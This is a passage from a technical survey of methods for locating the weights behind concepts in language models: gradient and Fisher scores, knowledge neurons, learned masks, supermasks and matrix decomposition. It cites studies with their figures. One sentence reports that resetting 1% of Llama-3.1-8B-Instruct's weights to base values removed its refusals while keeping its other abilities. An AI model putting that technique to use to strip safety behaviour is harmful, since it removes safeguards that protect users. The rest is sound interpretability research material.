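The second-order correction is exact here because the losses are quadratic. In a language model it is another approximation, and it takes far more computation, since a billion weights have 10¹⁸ second derivatives, one for every ordered pair. A common shortcut keeps only the second derivative for each weight on its own and so ignores interactions. In the four-weight network described earlier, deleting *b* or *c* alone raises the loss by 0.19, while deleting both raises it by 0.57. Ranking weights by the effect of deleting each one alone therefore undervalues weights that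 compensate for each other.

### Squared gradients

A Fisher score avoids second derivatives. It replaces the curvature with *F*, the average of the squared gradients of single examples, and estimates the increase in loss from deleting a weight *w* as ½*w*²*F*. This substitution is justified because the two quantities are equal on average if the model's probabilities are correct. In the earlier case where "safety" comes next 32% of the time, as the model predicts, the average gradient for its logit is zero. The average squared gradient is 0.32 × 0.68² + 0.68 × 0.32² = 0.218, and the curvature, *p*(1 − *p*), is also 0.218. A weight can therefore have a high Fisher score even when its average gradient is zero.

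It needs varied examples to do so. With one example per loss, as in the table, it gives *y* a score of 0, and it gives A and B the same score because squaring removes the sign. If the loss for *y* were instead the average of (*y* − 1)²/2 and (*y* − 3)²/2, the two gradients would be +1 and −1 and the score would be 2, which is the actual increase in loss from removing *y*. With (*y* − 0)²/2 and (*y* − 4)²/2, the score would be 8, although the loss would still increase by only 2. The score is accurate only when the examples vary as much as the model predicts.

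Training software normally returns the average gradient over a batch. Squaring that average can give a much smaller value than squaring each example's gradient and then averaging. For 16 independent examples whose gradients have an expected value of zero, the first value is typically only a sixteenth of the second.

### Following a weight to zero

All of these estimates use the loss at the weight's current value, and they fail when the model gives an answer a very high probability. Suppose the logit of a fact is a single weight with the value 5, which gives the right answer a probability of 99.3%. Deleting the weight lowers the probability to 50% and raises the loss by 0.69. The first-order estimate of this increase is 0.03, the second-order correction brings it to 0.12, and a Fisher score computed on the right answer alone is 0.0006. The estimates are too low because the loss is almost flat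 at 5 and becomes steep only closer to zero. These scores may therefore be least accurate for the weights behind the facts to which the model gives the highest probability.

Integrated gradients add up the gradient along the whole path:

L(0) − L(*w*) = −*w* ∫₀¹ *g*(α*w*) dα

Here *g*(α*w*) is the gradient when the weight has a fraction α of its value. The formula is exact for one weight, but in practice a sum over a few steps approximates the integral. For the confident fact, 20 steps give 0.63. The method also finds the weight *a* in the four-weight network, which has zero gradient and curvature at its full value because its neuron is at its ceiling. Scaling *a* down brings the neuron below the ceiling, where the gradient is not zero, so the exact integral gives the weight's true effect on the loss, 0.57.

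For a single weight, though, 20 steps take more computation than deleting the weight and running the model once. The method saves computation only when many weights shrink together along one path. Their scores then add up to the increase in the concept's loss from deleting them all, so *b* and *c* would each get 0.28, half the increase from deleting both. But each score depends on which other weights are shrinking, and halfway along the path the model may behave very differently from the trained one.

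The same scores apply to neurons. A neuron with activity *h* adds *h***v** to the layer's output, where **v** is its column of output weights. If **G** is the gradient of the loss with respect to that output, deleting the neuron changes the loss by −*h*(**v**·**G**), to first order. The gradient for a single weight *v*ⱼ is *hG*ⱼ, so that weight's score is −*v*ⱼ*hG*ⱼ. The neuron's first-order score is therefore the sum of its output weights' scores, provided they are summed before taking absolute values.

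### Signs, averages and thresholds

A positive score means that deleting the weight should raise the concept's loss, and a negative score means that deleting it should lower the loss. Signed scores suit a removal test, because deleting helpful and harmful weights together would hide the effect of both. Absolute values suit a search for all the weights involved in the concept. They select both parts of a pair that contribute +5 and −5 to a logit, while signed scores would select only the +5 part.

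The order of averaging and squaring also changes the ranking. Suppose one weight has gradients of +3 and −3 on two sentences, and another has +1 on both. Averaging first gives scores of 0 and 1, while squaring first gives 9 and 1. Averaging first favours weights that act the same way across the concept's examples, which is often what a researcher wants, but opposite effects cancel. Squaring first keeps those effects, but also keeps the noise from individual sentences. With only a few dozen positions per concept, as in Conceptizer's data, that noise could be large.

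No score comes with a natural threshold, so the size of the subnetwork depends largely on the cutoff the researcher chooses. A researcher can keep a fixed share of all weights, a fixed share of each layer, or every weight above some fraction of the highest score. Because gradients differ in scale from layer to layer, a single threshold for the whole model can select no weights from some layers. Keeping a fixed share of each layer avoids this, but it selects weights even in layers where none matter.

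The selection also applies only to the model used to compute the scores. Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, studied image generators, where an earlier method sums each weight's absolute gradients for a concept and selects the weights whose sums exceed a threshold. As they trained a model to forget the concept, the number of selected neurons changed after every step. A researcher who edits a language model in several steps should probably recompute the scores at each step.

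### Subtracting what all text needs

The highest scores often belong to weights that matter for nearly every sentence. Subtracting each weight's score on general text removes many of these from the top of the ranking. A weight that scores 5.0 on the concept and 4.8 on general text drops to 0.2, so it ranks below one that scores 1.0 and 0.1, which drops to 0.9.

For first-order, second-order and integrated-gradient scores, this is the same as scoring the difference between the two losses. Fisher scores behave differently because they square the gradients. If concept B in the example stands for general text, deleting *x* harms A by 4 and B by 0, so the search should find *x*. Subtracting the Fisher scores gives 2 − 2 = 0, which discards it. Subtracting the first-order estimates gives 2 − (−2) = 4, which is correct only because the two losses have the same curvature, so the errors cancel.

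The comparison text determines which weights count as general-purpose. Sentences with the same form as the concept's sentences make a stricter comparison than ordinary web pages. The two sets should also be about equally hard to predict. If the concept's sentences are harder, most of their gradients will be larger, and subtracting the comparison scores won't fully cancel the scores of general-purpose weights. Dividing each set of scores by its total before subtracting reduces this problem.

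### Storing scores for thousands of concepts

At two bytes per number, one full gradient of a billion-weight model takes 2 gigabytes, and the gradients for all 9,061 of Zheng and Shani's concepts take about 18 terabytes. Each concept also needs its own backward pass, because a single pass over all concepts returns only the sum of their gradients. One solution is to process the concepts one at a time and keep only the million highest scores for each, or 0.1% of the weights. This takes 54 gigabytes, at four bytes for each weight's position and two for its score, but it discards all lower scores, including those just below the cutoff.

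Another option is to score only an adapter. Zheng and Shani's adapter adds a pair of thin matrices, 16 numbers wide, to each attention and MLP matrix. For Llama-3.2-1B this adds 11.3 million weights, and storing their gradients for all concepts would take about 204 gigabytes. Before training, one matrix of each pair is zero, which makes the gradient of the other zero, so weight times gradient is zero for every adapter weight. After training, the scores are informative, but they reflect what the extra training added. A concept that the original model already handled well may depend mostly on weights outside the adapter.

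Scoring only some layers, or whole neurons instead of individual weights, saves more space. Llama-3.2-1B has 131,072 neurons, so storing one score for each neuron-concept pair takes 2.4 gigabytes. This assumes the concept is in the parts being scored, since a search confined to MLP layers can't find an attention head.

Random projections compress the whole gradient, so researchers don't have to choose layers. Multiplying the gradient by a suitable random matrix can reduce a billion numbers to 10,000, and the compressed gradients for all concepts take up 181 megabytes. The cosine similarity of two gradients (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles) typically changes by only about 0.01, so researchers can use the compressed gradients to find concepts that would change the model in similar ways. They can't tell from these gradients which weights are involved, because each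 of the 10,000 numbers combines values from all the weights. To identify the weights, they would still have to compute full gradients for the concepts of interest.

### Knowledge neurons

The best-known early search of this kind used integrated gradients on neurons. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) searched BERT, a model that fills in missing words, for the neurons behind 27,738 facts, such as Dublin being the capital of Ireland. For each fact, they had about nine differently worded prompts with the answer missing. They raised a neuron's activity from zero to its normal value in 20 steps and added up the gradient of the answer's probability at each step.

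For each prompt, they kept the neurons that scored more than 20% of the highest score. They then kept only the neurons shared by at least about 70% of a fact's prompts, to remove those that respond to the wording. They adjusted the 70% threshold for each relation, such as "capital", until a fact had between two and five neurons on average. The final average of 4.13 neurons per fact is therefore weak evidence of how many neurons a fact needs.

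Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activity raised it by 31%. For neurons chosen only because they were highly active, the changes were −1.5% and −1.3%. The gradient therefore adds information that activity alone lacks. Pairs of facts with different relations had an average of only 0.09 of these neurons in common, compared with 1.92 of the highly active ones. But the 29% reduction is relative, so an answer with a probability of 80% would fall to 57% and still rank first.

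Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same search to grammar and found one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Switching off the plural neuron also lowered the probability of other plural words, such as "several", and of "scattered", which often accompanies plural nouns but doesn't require one. Switching off such neurons overturned at most 5.2% of the model's choices between a correct and an incorrect form. They also cite an evaluation on facts, in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and data set. They conclude that the neurons hold patterns of which words go together, which they don't consider knowledge.

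The score measures a neuron's effect on the probability of a word, regardless of why that word is right, so the grammatical result doesn't show that the score is faulty. A researcher looking for the neurons behind a fact has to choose prompts that rule out grammar and word association. The small number of overturned answers is more damaging to the original claim, because it suggests that the few highest-scoring neurons account for only part of the behaviour.

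### Scores that don't use the concept's loss

Several recent studies of larger models select parts by concept without computing the gradient of a concept's loss. In *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models*, Hong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) wrote ten multiple-choice questions for each of 525 Wikipedia topics and tested 20 open models. For each topic, they ranked neurons by the absolute difference between their average activity on the topic's ten questions and their average activity on 50 questions about other topics. They then switched off the top 10% to 50% of neurons in every layer after the fifth.

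Their specialization score is the absolute gap between the remaining accuracy on other topics and on the chosen topic, divided by the original accuracy. Across the 20 models, its correlation with accuracy on the questions was 0.92. In the Qwen1.5 family, the score rose from 0.019 for the model with 0.5 billion weights to 0.184 for the one with 14 billion. This suggests that better models separate topics more, but the masks are large, and the same questions were used to choose and test the neurons. Because the gap is absolute, a mask that did more harm to the other topics would also count as specialized.

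Hong and colleagues also trained two models on texts about ten of the topics. Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 60% to 67% when they updated only the output columns of the most active neurons. It fell to 58% when they updated the same number of random columns, and rose to 63% when they updated all columns. The three methods ranked in the same order on Qwen2-7B. This is some evidence that the selected columns are useful places to store more about a topic, but the differences are smaller than the reported spreads of 10 to 30 points.

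Attention heads are a coarser unit to score. *From Concepts to Components* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2025) represents a concept as a direction in the activations, obtained, for example, by averaging activations over the concept's prompts. It then selects the 3 to 10 heads whose outputs have the highest cosine similarity to this direction. Cosine similarity ignores the size of a head's output, whereas a first-order score, which multiplies the output by the gradient, would take it into account. For example, cosine similarity ranks a head with an output of length 0.1 and a similarity of 0.9 above one with length 10 and similarity 0.3, although the first adds 0.09 along the direction and the second adds 3.

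The selected heads nevertheless had a strong effect. In Gemma-2-2B-it, Su and colleagues chose five of 208 heads for "French" and reversed the sign of their output. The share of French questions that the model answered in French fell from 85.35% to 1.66%. This doesn't show that the model needs these heads to answer in French, because reversing a head is a stronger change than deleting it and pushes the model away from French. Not every selection is specific to its concept, either. After they reversed the heads chosen for "San Francisco", the model named New York and London when asked for cities in California.

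They also amplified five heads for "reasoning". This raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 84.61% to 85.44% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (about 11 of 1,319 questions) and from 54.36% to 56.71% in Gemma-7B. Since they chose the heads using 100 of the test questions (without the answers) and searched for the best amplification, gains this small are weak evidence.

Cui, Yu and colleagues (2026) come closer to a first-order score in *DV-Lens*. They specify a concept as a set of tokens and subtract the average of the other concepts to get a target that captures what sets this concept apart. They trace the target back through the later layers using gradients averaged over many prompts, then calculate how strongly each column of an attention or MLP matrix would promote it. The score describes a column's effect if it were active, so a column can score highly for a concept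 even if it is never active on text about that concept.

To check such predictions, they made small changes along the columns in 720 cases from nine models. The predicted direction of change was right for 98.0% of the token logits. But only 40.7% of the 64 tokens predicted to rise or fall most were among those that did. The figure was 21.4% in the earliest layers sampled and 67.2% in the latest, as one would expect if errors build up over the remaining layers. A prediction for a small change can be wrong about a deletion, as *x* shows for concept B.

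Cui and colleagues then edited the highest-scoring columns, removing only the part of each column that pointed towards the concept. Editing 5% of the columns removed the original answer in 61 of the 66 cases where the model had been right. Replacing it with a chosen answer worked in 23 of the 66. Replacement is a harder test, because general damage to a model can remove an answer but is unlikely to produce a particular new one.

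## Learning a mask that picks out a concept's weights

Scoring methods rate each weight using gradients, usually from the complete model, so they tend to undervalue weights that compensate for one another. Mask learning instead selects the whole set of weights together. It freezes the model's weights and trains a mask by gradient descent until removing the selected weights, or keeping only them, has the effect the researcher specified.

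### One trainable score per weight

Gradient descent needs quantities that can change by small amounts, but the entries of a mask are all 0 or 1. Each weight therefore has a trainable score *l*, which the method converts into a 0 or 1 at every training step. Gumbel-sigmoid sampling, a common way to do this, draws two random numbers U₁ and U₂ between 0 and 1 and computes

*s* = σ((*l* − ln(ln U₁ / ln U₂)) / τ)

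where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) and the temperature τ controls how close *s* usually is to 0 or 1. The mask entry *m* is 1 if *s* is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. This happens to make the probability of a 1 exactly σ(*l*), so a score of 2 selects the weight in 88% of steps. With τ = 1, U₁ = 0.3 and U₂ = 0.8, for example, *s* is 0.58 and the weight is in. With U₁ = 0.1 instead, *s* is 0.42 and the weight is out.

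The jump at 0.5 has no useful slope, so a straight-through estimator runs the model with the hard 0 or 1 but computes the gradient with the slope of *s*. That slope is *s*(1 − *s*)/τ, which is 0.24 in both draws. In a removal search, the model runs with (1 − *m*)*w* in place of the weight *w*, so the gradient of the concept's loss with respect to *m* is −*wg*. This is the first-order score again, but the search recomputes it at every step with a different random selection of other weights removed.

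The four-weight network shows why this helps. With all weights present, *b* and *c* each score 0.12, and *a* scores 0 because its neuron is at its ceiling. In steps that remove *b*, the score of *c* rises to 0.27 because *b* no longer compensates for it. In steps that remove *a*, the neuron is below its ceiling and *a* scores 2. This overstates its real effect of 0.57 but has the right sign, so a search aimed at raising the concept's loss will start to select *a*. The weight *d* is 0 and always scores 0.

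A density penalty keeps useless weights like *d* out of the mask. It adds to the loss λ times the expected density, which is the average of σ(*l*). With *N* maskable weights, each selected weight adds λ/*N*, so it tends to stay in the mask only if it lowers the other losses by more than that. The researcher still sets a cutoff by choosing λ.

Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, use continuous sparsification, a version without random draws. The mask entry for a score *l* is σ(*l*/T), and T shrinks by a factor of 1.001 at each step. A score of 0.05 gives an entry of 0.51 at the start and 0.999 after 5,000 steps, so the mask becomes almost binary by itself. Each mask took 4 to 12 hours on one graphics processor. At that rate, masks for all 9,061 of Zheng and Shani's concepts would take one processor between 4 and 12 years, so gradient scores, which take less compute, would have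 to narrow down the concepts first.

### Removing small sets of facts from GPT-2

Earlier studies had used masks to find subnetworks for whole tasks or languages. Bayazit and colleagues, who first posted their work in 2023 and published it in 2024, looked for the weights behind a few dozen facts or fewer. Each of their seven WordNet targets contains 11 to 19 facts around one word, such as "A district is a region" for "location". Their three ConceptNet targets each contain 36 to 40 facts of many kinds about fruit, the sun or swimming. They trained masks on four losses:

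- The suppression loss measures how far the model's prediction for a target fact, after removal, is from giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability.
- The first maintenance loss measures how far its predictions for other facts have moved from the original model's.
- The second maintenance loss does the same for Wikipedia text.
- The density loss is the average of σ(*l*).

The suppression loss had a weight of 1.5, each maintenance loss had a weight of 1, and the density loss had a weight of 2, rising to 3 in the second half of training. The other facts included thousands that had the same sentence form as the targets but shared no subject or answer with them. The mask covered only the attention and MLP matrices in the upper half of the model.

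The table shows how removing the selected parts changed the perplexity of GPT-2 small. Before removal, the perplexity was 162 on the WordNet targets and 429 on the ConceptNet targets. The random controls removed equally large shares of each matrix.

| Removed parts | Share of maskable weights | Target facts | Other facts | Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet: learned weights | 1.4% | +590.9 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
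| WordNet: random weights | 1.4% | +24.3 | +14.6 | +2.2 |
| WordNet: learned neurons | 4.7% | +715.9 | +22.2 | +4.1 |
| WordNet: random neurons | 4.7% | +23.8 | +8.3 | +8.3 |
| ConceptNet: learned weights | 0.9% | +636.4 | +2.8 | +0.2 |
| ConceptNet: random weights | 0.9% | +21.0 | +14.6 | +1.5 |
| ConceptNet: learned neurons | 5.1% | +22,422.0 | +71.9 | +5.4 |
| ConceptNet: random neurons | 5.1% | +110.7 | +70.4 | +11.2 |

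On both data sets, weight masks harm other facts much less than neuron masks do. On WordNet, removing the learned neurons even harms other facts more than removing random neurons. But the weight masks are small only relative to the model. In GPT-2 small, they select 1.4% of the maskable weights, or about 600,000, for an average of 14 facts.

The WordNet average of 590.9 also covers a wide range, from 62.3 for the facts about "building" to 2,216.9 for those about "magnitude". Log probabilities are less sensitive to extremes, and they fell by 1.1 on average, so a correct answer kept about a third of its original probability. Before removal, the perplexity was 162, which corresponds to a probability of only about 0.6%, and the correct answer ranked 45th on average. The masks therefore weakened associations that were mostly too weak to determine the model's answer.

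The method also worked on larger versions of GPT-2, though less evenly. Over three WordNet targets and two runs each, target perplexity rose by 256 in the medium model, 5,780 in the large one and 537 in the 1.5-billion-parameter XL model, while perplexity on other facts rose by about 3 in each. One of the two medium runs for "communication" failed to suppress its facts at all. Results also depended on the settings. In a small comparison, giving the suppression loss three times the weight of every other loss raised target perplexity by 12,516, while giving the Wikipedia loss that extra weight raised it by only 17. Searching all twelve blocks of GPT-2 small instead of the upper six tripled the masks' density, making them about six times as large, but they suppressed the targets less and harmed other facts more.

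### What each loss contributes

Bayazit and colleagues repeated the search for three WordNet targets, leaving out one loss at a time.

| Loss left out | Density | Target facts | Other facts | Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4% | +378.1 | +1.6 | +0.5 |
| Suppression | 0.5% | −7.2 | −3.2 | +0.2 |
| Other facts | 0.2% | +21,141.1 | +1,697.5 | +0.2 |
| Wikipedia text | 0.8% | +259.8 | +9.0 | +25.9 |

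Without the loss on other facts, the search found a mask one seventh the size that had a far stronger effect on the targets, because it damaged the recall of facts in general. Perplexity on Wikipedia text hardly changed, so a researcher who checked only ordinary text would have thought the result was excellent. The search was not tested without the density loss, because the mask then stays near its initial size.

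They also tested the finished masks on 20 other wordings of each relation. For three WordNet targets, removal raised perplexity by 492 to 916, while perplexity on other facts changed little or fell. But GPT-2 small's perplexity on these wordings was roughly 3,200 before removal, so the rise is only about a fifth. With the wording used in training, removal at least doubled perplexity on the same three targets. The masks seem to depend partly on how the fact is worded.

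### Different runs select different weights

If a set of facts depended on one particular set of weights, repeated searches should find roughly the same mask. Bayazit and colleagues ran the search three times for each of three targets, changing only the random seed. On average, 3.7% of the weights selected in at least one run appeared in all three. When they compared masks for three different targets trained with the same seed, the figure was 3.56%. Both figures are far above what uniformly random selection would give, because the masks are densest in the same few places, including three attention heads. But within those places, masks that suppress the same facts overlap barely more than masks that suppress different facts.

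Combining the three masks for one target points the same way. The table gives averages over three targets.

| Weights removed | Density | Target facts | Other facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mask | 1.2% | +379.1 | +0.7 |
| In any of the three masks | 3.1% | +1,984.4 | +44.9 |
| In at least two | 0.5% | +4.9 | +4.5 |
| In all three | 0.1% | +7.9 | +3.7 |

Removing only the weights that the runs have in common does almost nothing to the target facts, so those weights are not an essential core. Removing every weight that any run selected suppresses the facts much more, but it also harms other facts. One explanation is that many different sets of weights contribute a little to each fact, and each search stops once it has removed enough of them. Neuron masks were more consistent across runs, with 34% to 44% overlap, but less specific.

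Bayazit and colleagues checked that a mask's effect doesn't depend on the exact choice of weights. They removed more weights at random, in steps of 0.5%, and the model did not regain the target facts. So a mask can be robust to small changes without being unique.

### Does the model lose the knowledge?

Bayazit and colleagues used CommonsenseQA, a benchmark with five answer choices per question, to see whether the removed knowledge was still available for other uses. They identified the ConceptNet facts behind 363 of its test questions and trained a mask to suppress those facts. They then removed the weights the mask picked out from GPT-2 small and fine-tuned the model on the benchmark's training questions.

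| What they fine-tuned | Accuracy of complete model | After removing learned weights | After removing random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a new answer layer | 37.2% | 22.8% | 34.0% |
| LoRA adapter | 48.7% | 44.7% | 46.9% |
| All weights | 42.8% | 39.2% | 45.2% |

With only a new answer layer, the model did little better than guessing. With an adapter or full fine-tuning, it lost only about 4 points, or roughly 14 questions. Fine-tuning may have restored the knowledge or found another way to access it, and the test can't show which.

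They then split the facts randomly into halves and trained a mask for each half. On average, a mask lowered accuracy on its own half by 3.6 points more than on the other half. This is some evidence that each mask is specific to its own facts, but the difference varied widely. With the adapter, the difference was about two questions per half.

### Masks that reproduce a behaviour

A mask can also be trained for the isolation test, so that the selected weights produce the behaviour by themselves. Bayazit and colleagues did this with a loss that rewards the subnetwork for predicting the target facts by itself. The masks contained only 0.2% of the weights. Removing those weights from the complete model raised perplexity by 154 on the target facts but also by 84 on other facts. The effect on other facts is expected, because a subnetwork that must produce the target facts by itself has to include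 the weights that make any suitable noun likely. A mask for removal should leave those weights out. Combining the new loss with the original four restored specificity but increased the masks to 4.3% of the weights.

*Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) introduces DiscoGP, a method that trains a mask to pass both tests. One loss rewards the subnetwork for reproducing the original model's answers on its own. Another rewards the rest of the model for giving all possible answers the same probability, and a third keeps the subnetwork small. DiscoGP masks weights and also the connections that carry the output of one attention head or MLP layer to a later one. Yu and colleagues call the resulting subnetwork a sheaf.

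They applied it to GPT-2 small. In one task, the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary" rather than "John". Other tasks test grammatical agreement, such as "this sketch" rather than "this sketches", and facts, such as the capital of Canada.

| Task | Accuracy of subnetwork alone | Accuracy without subnetwork | Weights kept | Connections kept |
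|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 100% | 49.2% | 1.79% | 2.03% |
| Agreement of "this" and noun | 95.3% | 51.7% | 0.19% | 1.92% |
| Facts | 93.1% | 0.6% | 2.77% | 2.91% |

Guessing gives 50% on the first two tasks and almost 0% on facts, so the rest of the model performed close to chance in every case. Masking weights alone gave nearly the same accuracy, for example 98.4% on names with 1.87% of the weights, but masking connections gives a simpler structure. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) found in an earlier version of the work, *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, that weight-only masks kept at least some weights in 73% to 96% of the model's components.

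The masks also combine well. Yu and colleagues merged masks for pairs of grammatical tasks, and the merged subnetworks scored between 80% and 100% on each task. This is an easier test than combining masks to remove weights, because merging only adds weights to a subnetwork that already works.

These masks aren't unique either. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) applied the connection part of DiscoGP to the task with names and added a penalty for reusing connections from an earlier mask. They obtained two masks that both scored 100% but shared only 4.1% of their combined connections. After 20 runs, all the masks shared just 11 of 7,382 connections. Even without the penalty, they shared only 20 of 6,560.

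The choice of loss affects how much the masks from different runs overlap. Using another method for masking connections, Chen and colleagues found that the two least similar masks overlapped by 6% when the loss depended only on the right answer, and by 34% when it compared the probabilities of all tokens. Matching all the probabilities constrains the search more, but it may also keep parts of the model that have little to do with the concept.

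### Bigram subnetworks

Chang and Bergen looked for the weights behind a much more general behaviour, bigram prediction. A bigram model predicts the next token from the current token alone, using how often one follows the other. Chang and Bergen trained masks so that the remaining weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models would make these predictions, then measured the correlation between each subnetwork's losses on individual tokens and the bigram model's. In Pythia-1B, a subnetwork of 1.4 million weights, or 0.17% of those outside the embeddings (the matrices that convert tokens to activations and back), reached a correlation of 0.959. The complete model's correlation was lower, at 0.632, because it also uses earlier context.

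About 10 million weights were enough to get close to the best correlation in models of every size. The first MLP layer contained the largest share of the selected weights. Removing the subnetwork from the complete model made it repeat a single frequent token, while removing random weights from the same matrices had almost no effect. Chang and Bergen also trained a separate mask to preserve the model's ordinary predictions. It included 38% of the subnetwork's weights, about 15 times as many as expected by chance.

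This is good evidence that the selected weights matter for prediction in general, but weaker evidence that the model uses them to make bigram predictions. The full model doesn't behave like a bigram model, and Chang and Bergen don't claim that it makes bigram predictions internally.

### Masks over changes in weights

Two methods from 2026 apply masks to the difference between two versions of a model. *Crafting Reversible SFT Behaviors in Large Language Models* (2026) starts with a base model and a fine-tuned one. A mask entry of 0 gives a weight its base value, and an entry of 1 gives it its fine-tuned value. To save memory, the method learns one number for each row of a matrix and one for each column, and multiplies a weight's row and column numbers to get its mask entry. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns needs 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million, but the method can no longer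 select each weight independently.

*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) uses a smooth function that keeps a chosen number of entries, so it needs no density penalty, random sampling or straight-through gradient. On a benchmark for locating the parts of a model behind a behaviour, it scored 5.6, and the next best method scored 1.95. Resetting 1% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's weights to their values in the base model stopped it from refusing requests while preserving its other abilities.

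Resetting a weight to its value in an earlier version of the model is less disruptive than deleting it, because both values come from a working model. But resetting can only locate weights that changed between the two versions. Most concepts form during the original training, so a researcher would need a checkpoint from before the model learned the concept.

*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* learns masks at several levels at once, from whole blocks to individual neurons, with a separate density penalty for each level. This avoids learning a score for every weight, but it can't separate concepts that share a neuron.

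### When the search creates the behaviour

Selecting weights is a form of training, so a mask can produce a behaviour that the original weights never learned. Zhou, Lan and colleagues showed in 2019 that a mask alone can make an untrained image classifier perform far better than chance, and called such masks "supermasks". In 2020, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues found a mask that made a large network with random weights classify photographs as well as a smaller trained network.

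This is possible because there are so many subsets to choose from. Twenty random numbers between −1 and 1 have 1,048,576 subsets, and one of them will usually sum to within about 0.00001 of a target such as 0.5. A network offers a similar choice among the weights at every neuron. DiscoGP's masks for facts keep 2.77% of about 85 million weights, and that choice could encode roughly 15 million bits. The 2024 version of the work used about 800 facts per relation, whose answers would take only about 12,000 bits to list. The 93.1% accuracy was measured on the facts used to train the masks, so it doesn't rule out that the masks themselves store some of the answers.

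Chang and Bergen checked for this problem. They replaced every layer of Pythia-1B with random weights but kept the trained embeddings, then searched for a bigram subnetwork again. Without a density penalty, its correlation with bigram predictions was 0.986, compared with 0.987 in the trained model. With random embeddings as well, it was 0.896. A mask could therefore produce the behaviour without trained layers. But these masks keep about half of all weights, so the comparison does not show whether random layers would do as well if the mask kept only 0.17% of them.

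A similar caution applies to speech models. In *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models*, Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026) applied DiscoGP to HuBERT, Wav2Vec 2.0 and random versions of both. On a task with 15 vowels, the masked Wav2Vec model classified 85.6% of test recordings correctly, compared with 74.3% for the masked random version and 55.3% for the complete pretrained model with a newly trained output layer. Wei and colleagues conclude that the masks reflect pretraining because the pretrained versions usually do better, commonly by about 10 points. But most of the accuracy on the vowel task doesn't require pretraining, and in detecting fake speech the masked random version of Wav2Vec did as well as the pretrained one.

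As a safeguard, researchers can run the same search, at the same density, on a model with random layers and credit the trained weights only with the difference. The comparison should use new examples, so that a mask can't succeed by storing answers. Removing the subnetwork from the complete model then tests whether the model relies on it. Passing both tests still doesn't meet Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey's stricter requirement, because the losses cover only the subnetwork and its complement, not other combinations of weights.

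### When suppression breaks the output

Masks trained for removal have a different weakness, which is that the suppression loss lowers the logit of every likely word, not just the correct answer. The loss is lowest when every token is equally likely, so it pushes each token's logit down by its probability minus 1/V, where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. If "restaurant" has a probability of 30% after "A café is a" and "bar" has 10%, the loss pushes their logits down by about 0.3 and 0.1.

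A mask can therefore reduce the loss by shrinking the logits while leaving the knowledge intact. Suppose three words have logits of 4, 2 and 0, which give the first a probability of 87%. Dividing all three logits by ten lowers this to 40%, but the words stay in the same order, and multiplying by ten restores the original probabilities. Bayazit and colleagues also left the lower half of the model unchanged, so any information about cafés stored there is still present after removal.

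The researchers kept other facts of the same form, which prevents the mask from simply weakening all such sentences. The rank of the correct answer is also a useful check because it doesn't change when all logits shrink together. On WordNet, removing the weights the masks picked out worsened the average rank by 321 places, compared with 12 for random weights, so the masks did more than flatten the probabilities. For the facts about "representation", though, the average rank worsened by only 38 places.

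*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) extends Bayazit and colleagues' approach to neurons and attention heads, and trains a separate mask for each fact-task pair. For tasks that offer a choice of answers, it adds a loss that raises the combined probability of the wrong options, so the model has to choose a different answer instead of losing the ability to choose.

Each mask also has to preserve the same fact in other tasks, and the study found masks that do. When a mask does this, either the model stores the fact more than once or the mask has blocked only one route to it. If a mask is trained on a single task, a researcher can't tell whether it has removed the fact entirely or only one copy of it or one route to it. Researchers should therefore test the target facts in several tasks and wordings before concluding that the model stores them in the selected weights.

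## Splitting weight matrices into components instead of single weights

A mask keeps or deletes each weight as a whole, so it can't separate two concepts that share a weight. Decomposition methods instead write a weight matrix as a sum of simpler matrices, called components, and remove a component by subtracting it. One concept can then account for part of the value of thousands of weights, with the rest coming from other concepts.

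### Rank-one components

The simplest component is a rank-one matrix **uv**ᵀ, which has one input direction **v** and one output direction **u**. Its entry in row *i* and column *j* is *u*ᵢ*v*ⱼ. It multiplies **u** by the dot product of the input and **v**, so an input at right angles to **v** produces an output of zero.

The table extends the earlier two-weight example, (3, 1), to a 2 × 2 matrix made of two such components. Component A has **u** = (2, 2) and **v** = (1, 1), and component B has **u** = (1, −1) and **v** = (1, −1). As before, the input (1, 1) retrieves fact A and the input (1, −1) retrieves fact B.

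| | Whole matrix | Component A | Component B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First row | 3, 1 | 2, 2 | 1, −1 |
| Second row | 1, 3 | 2, 2 | −1, 1 |
| Output for fact A | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | (0, 0) |
| Output for fact B | (2, −2) | (0, 0) | (2, −2) |

No set of single weights isolates either fact. To silence fact B, a mask has to make both outputs zero for the input (1, −1). The first output is zero only if the mask deletes both weights in the first row, since it is 2 if the mask keeps both, 3 if it keeps only the first and −1 if it keeps only the second. The mask must also delete both weights in the second row, and the same holds for fact A's input, so a mask can silence either fact only by deleting the whole matrix. Subtracting component B silences fact B and leaves fact A unchanged.

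Rank-one components are also compact. Storing one component of a matrix with 768 rows and 3,072 columns takes 3,840 numbers, while storing the whole matrix takes about 2.4 million.

Like a list of weights, a matrix can be split in many ways. The matrix in the example is also the sum of two rank-one matrices, one containing only its first row and the other only its second. To choose between splits, a researcher has to consider the inputs the model receives. If these are only (1, 1) and (1, −1), each input needs one component from the split in the table but both components from the split into rows. Most decomposition methods look for a split in which each input needs few components, but they differ in how they determine which components an input needs.

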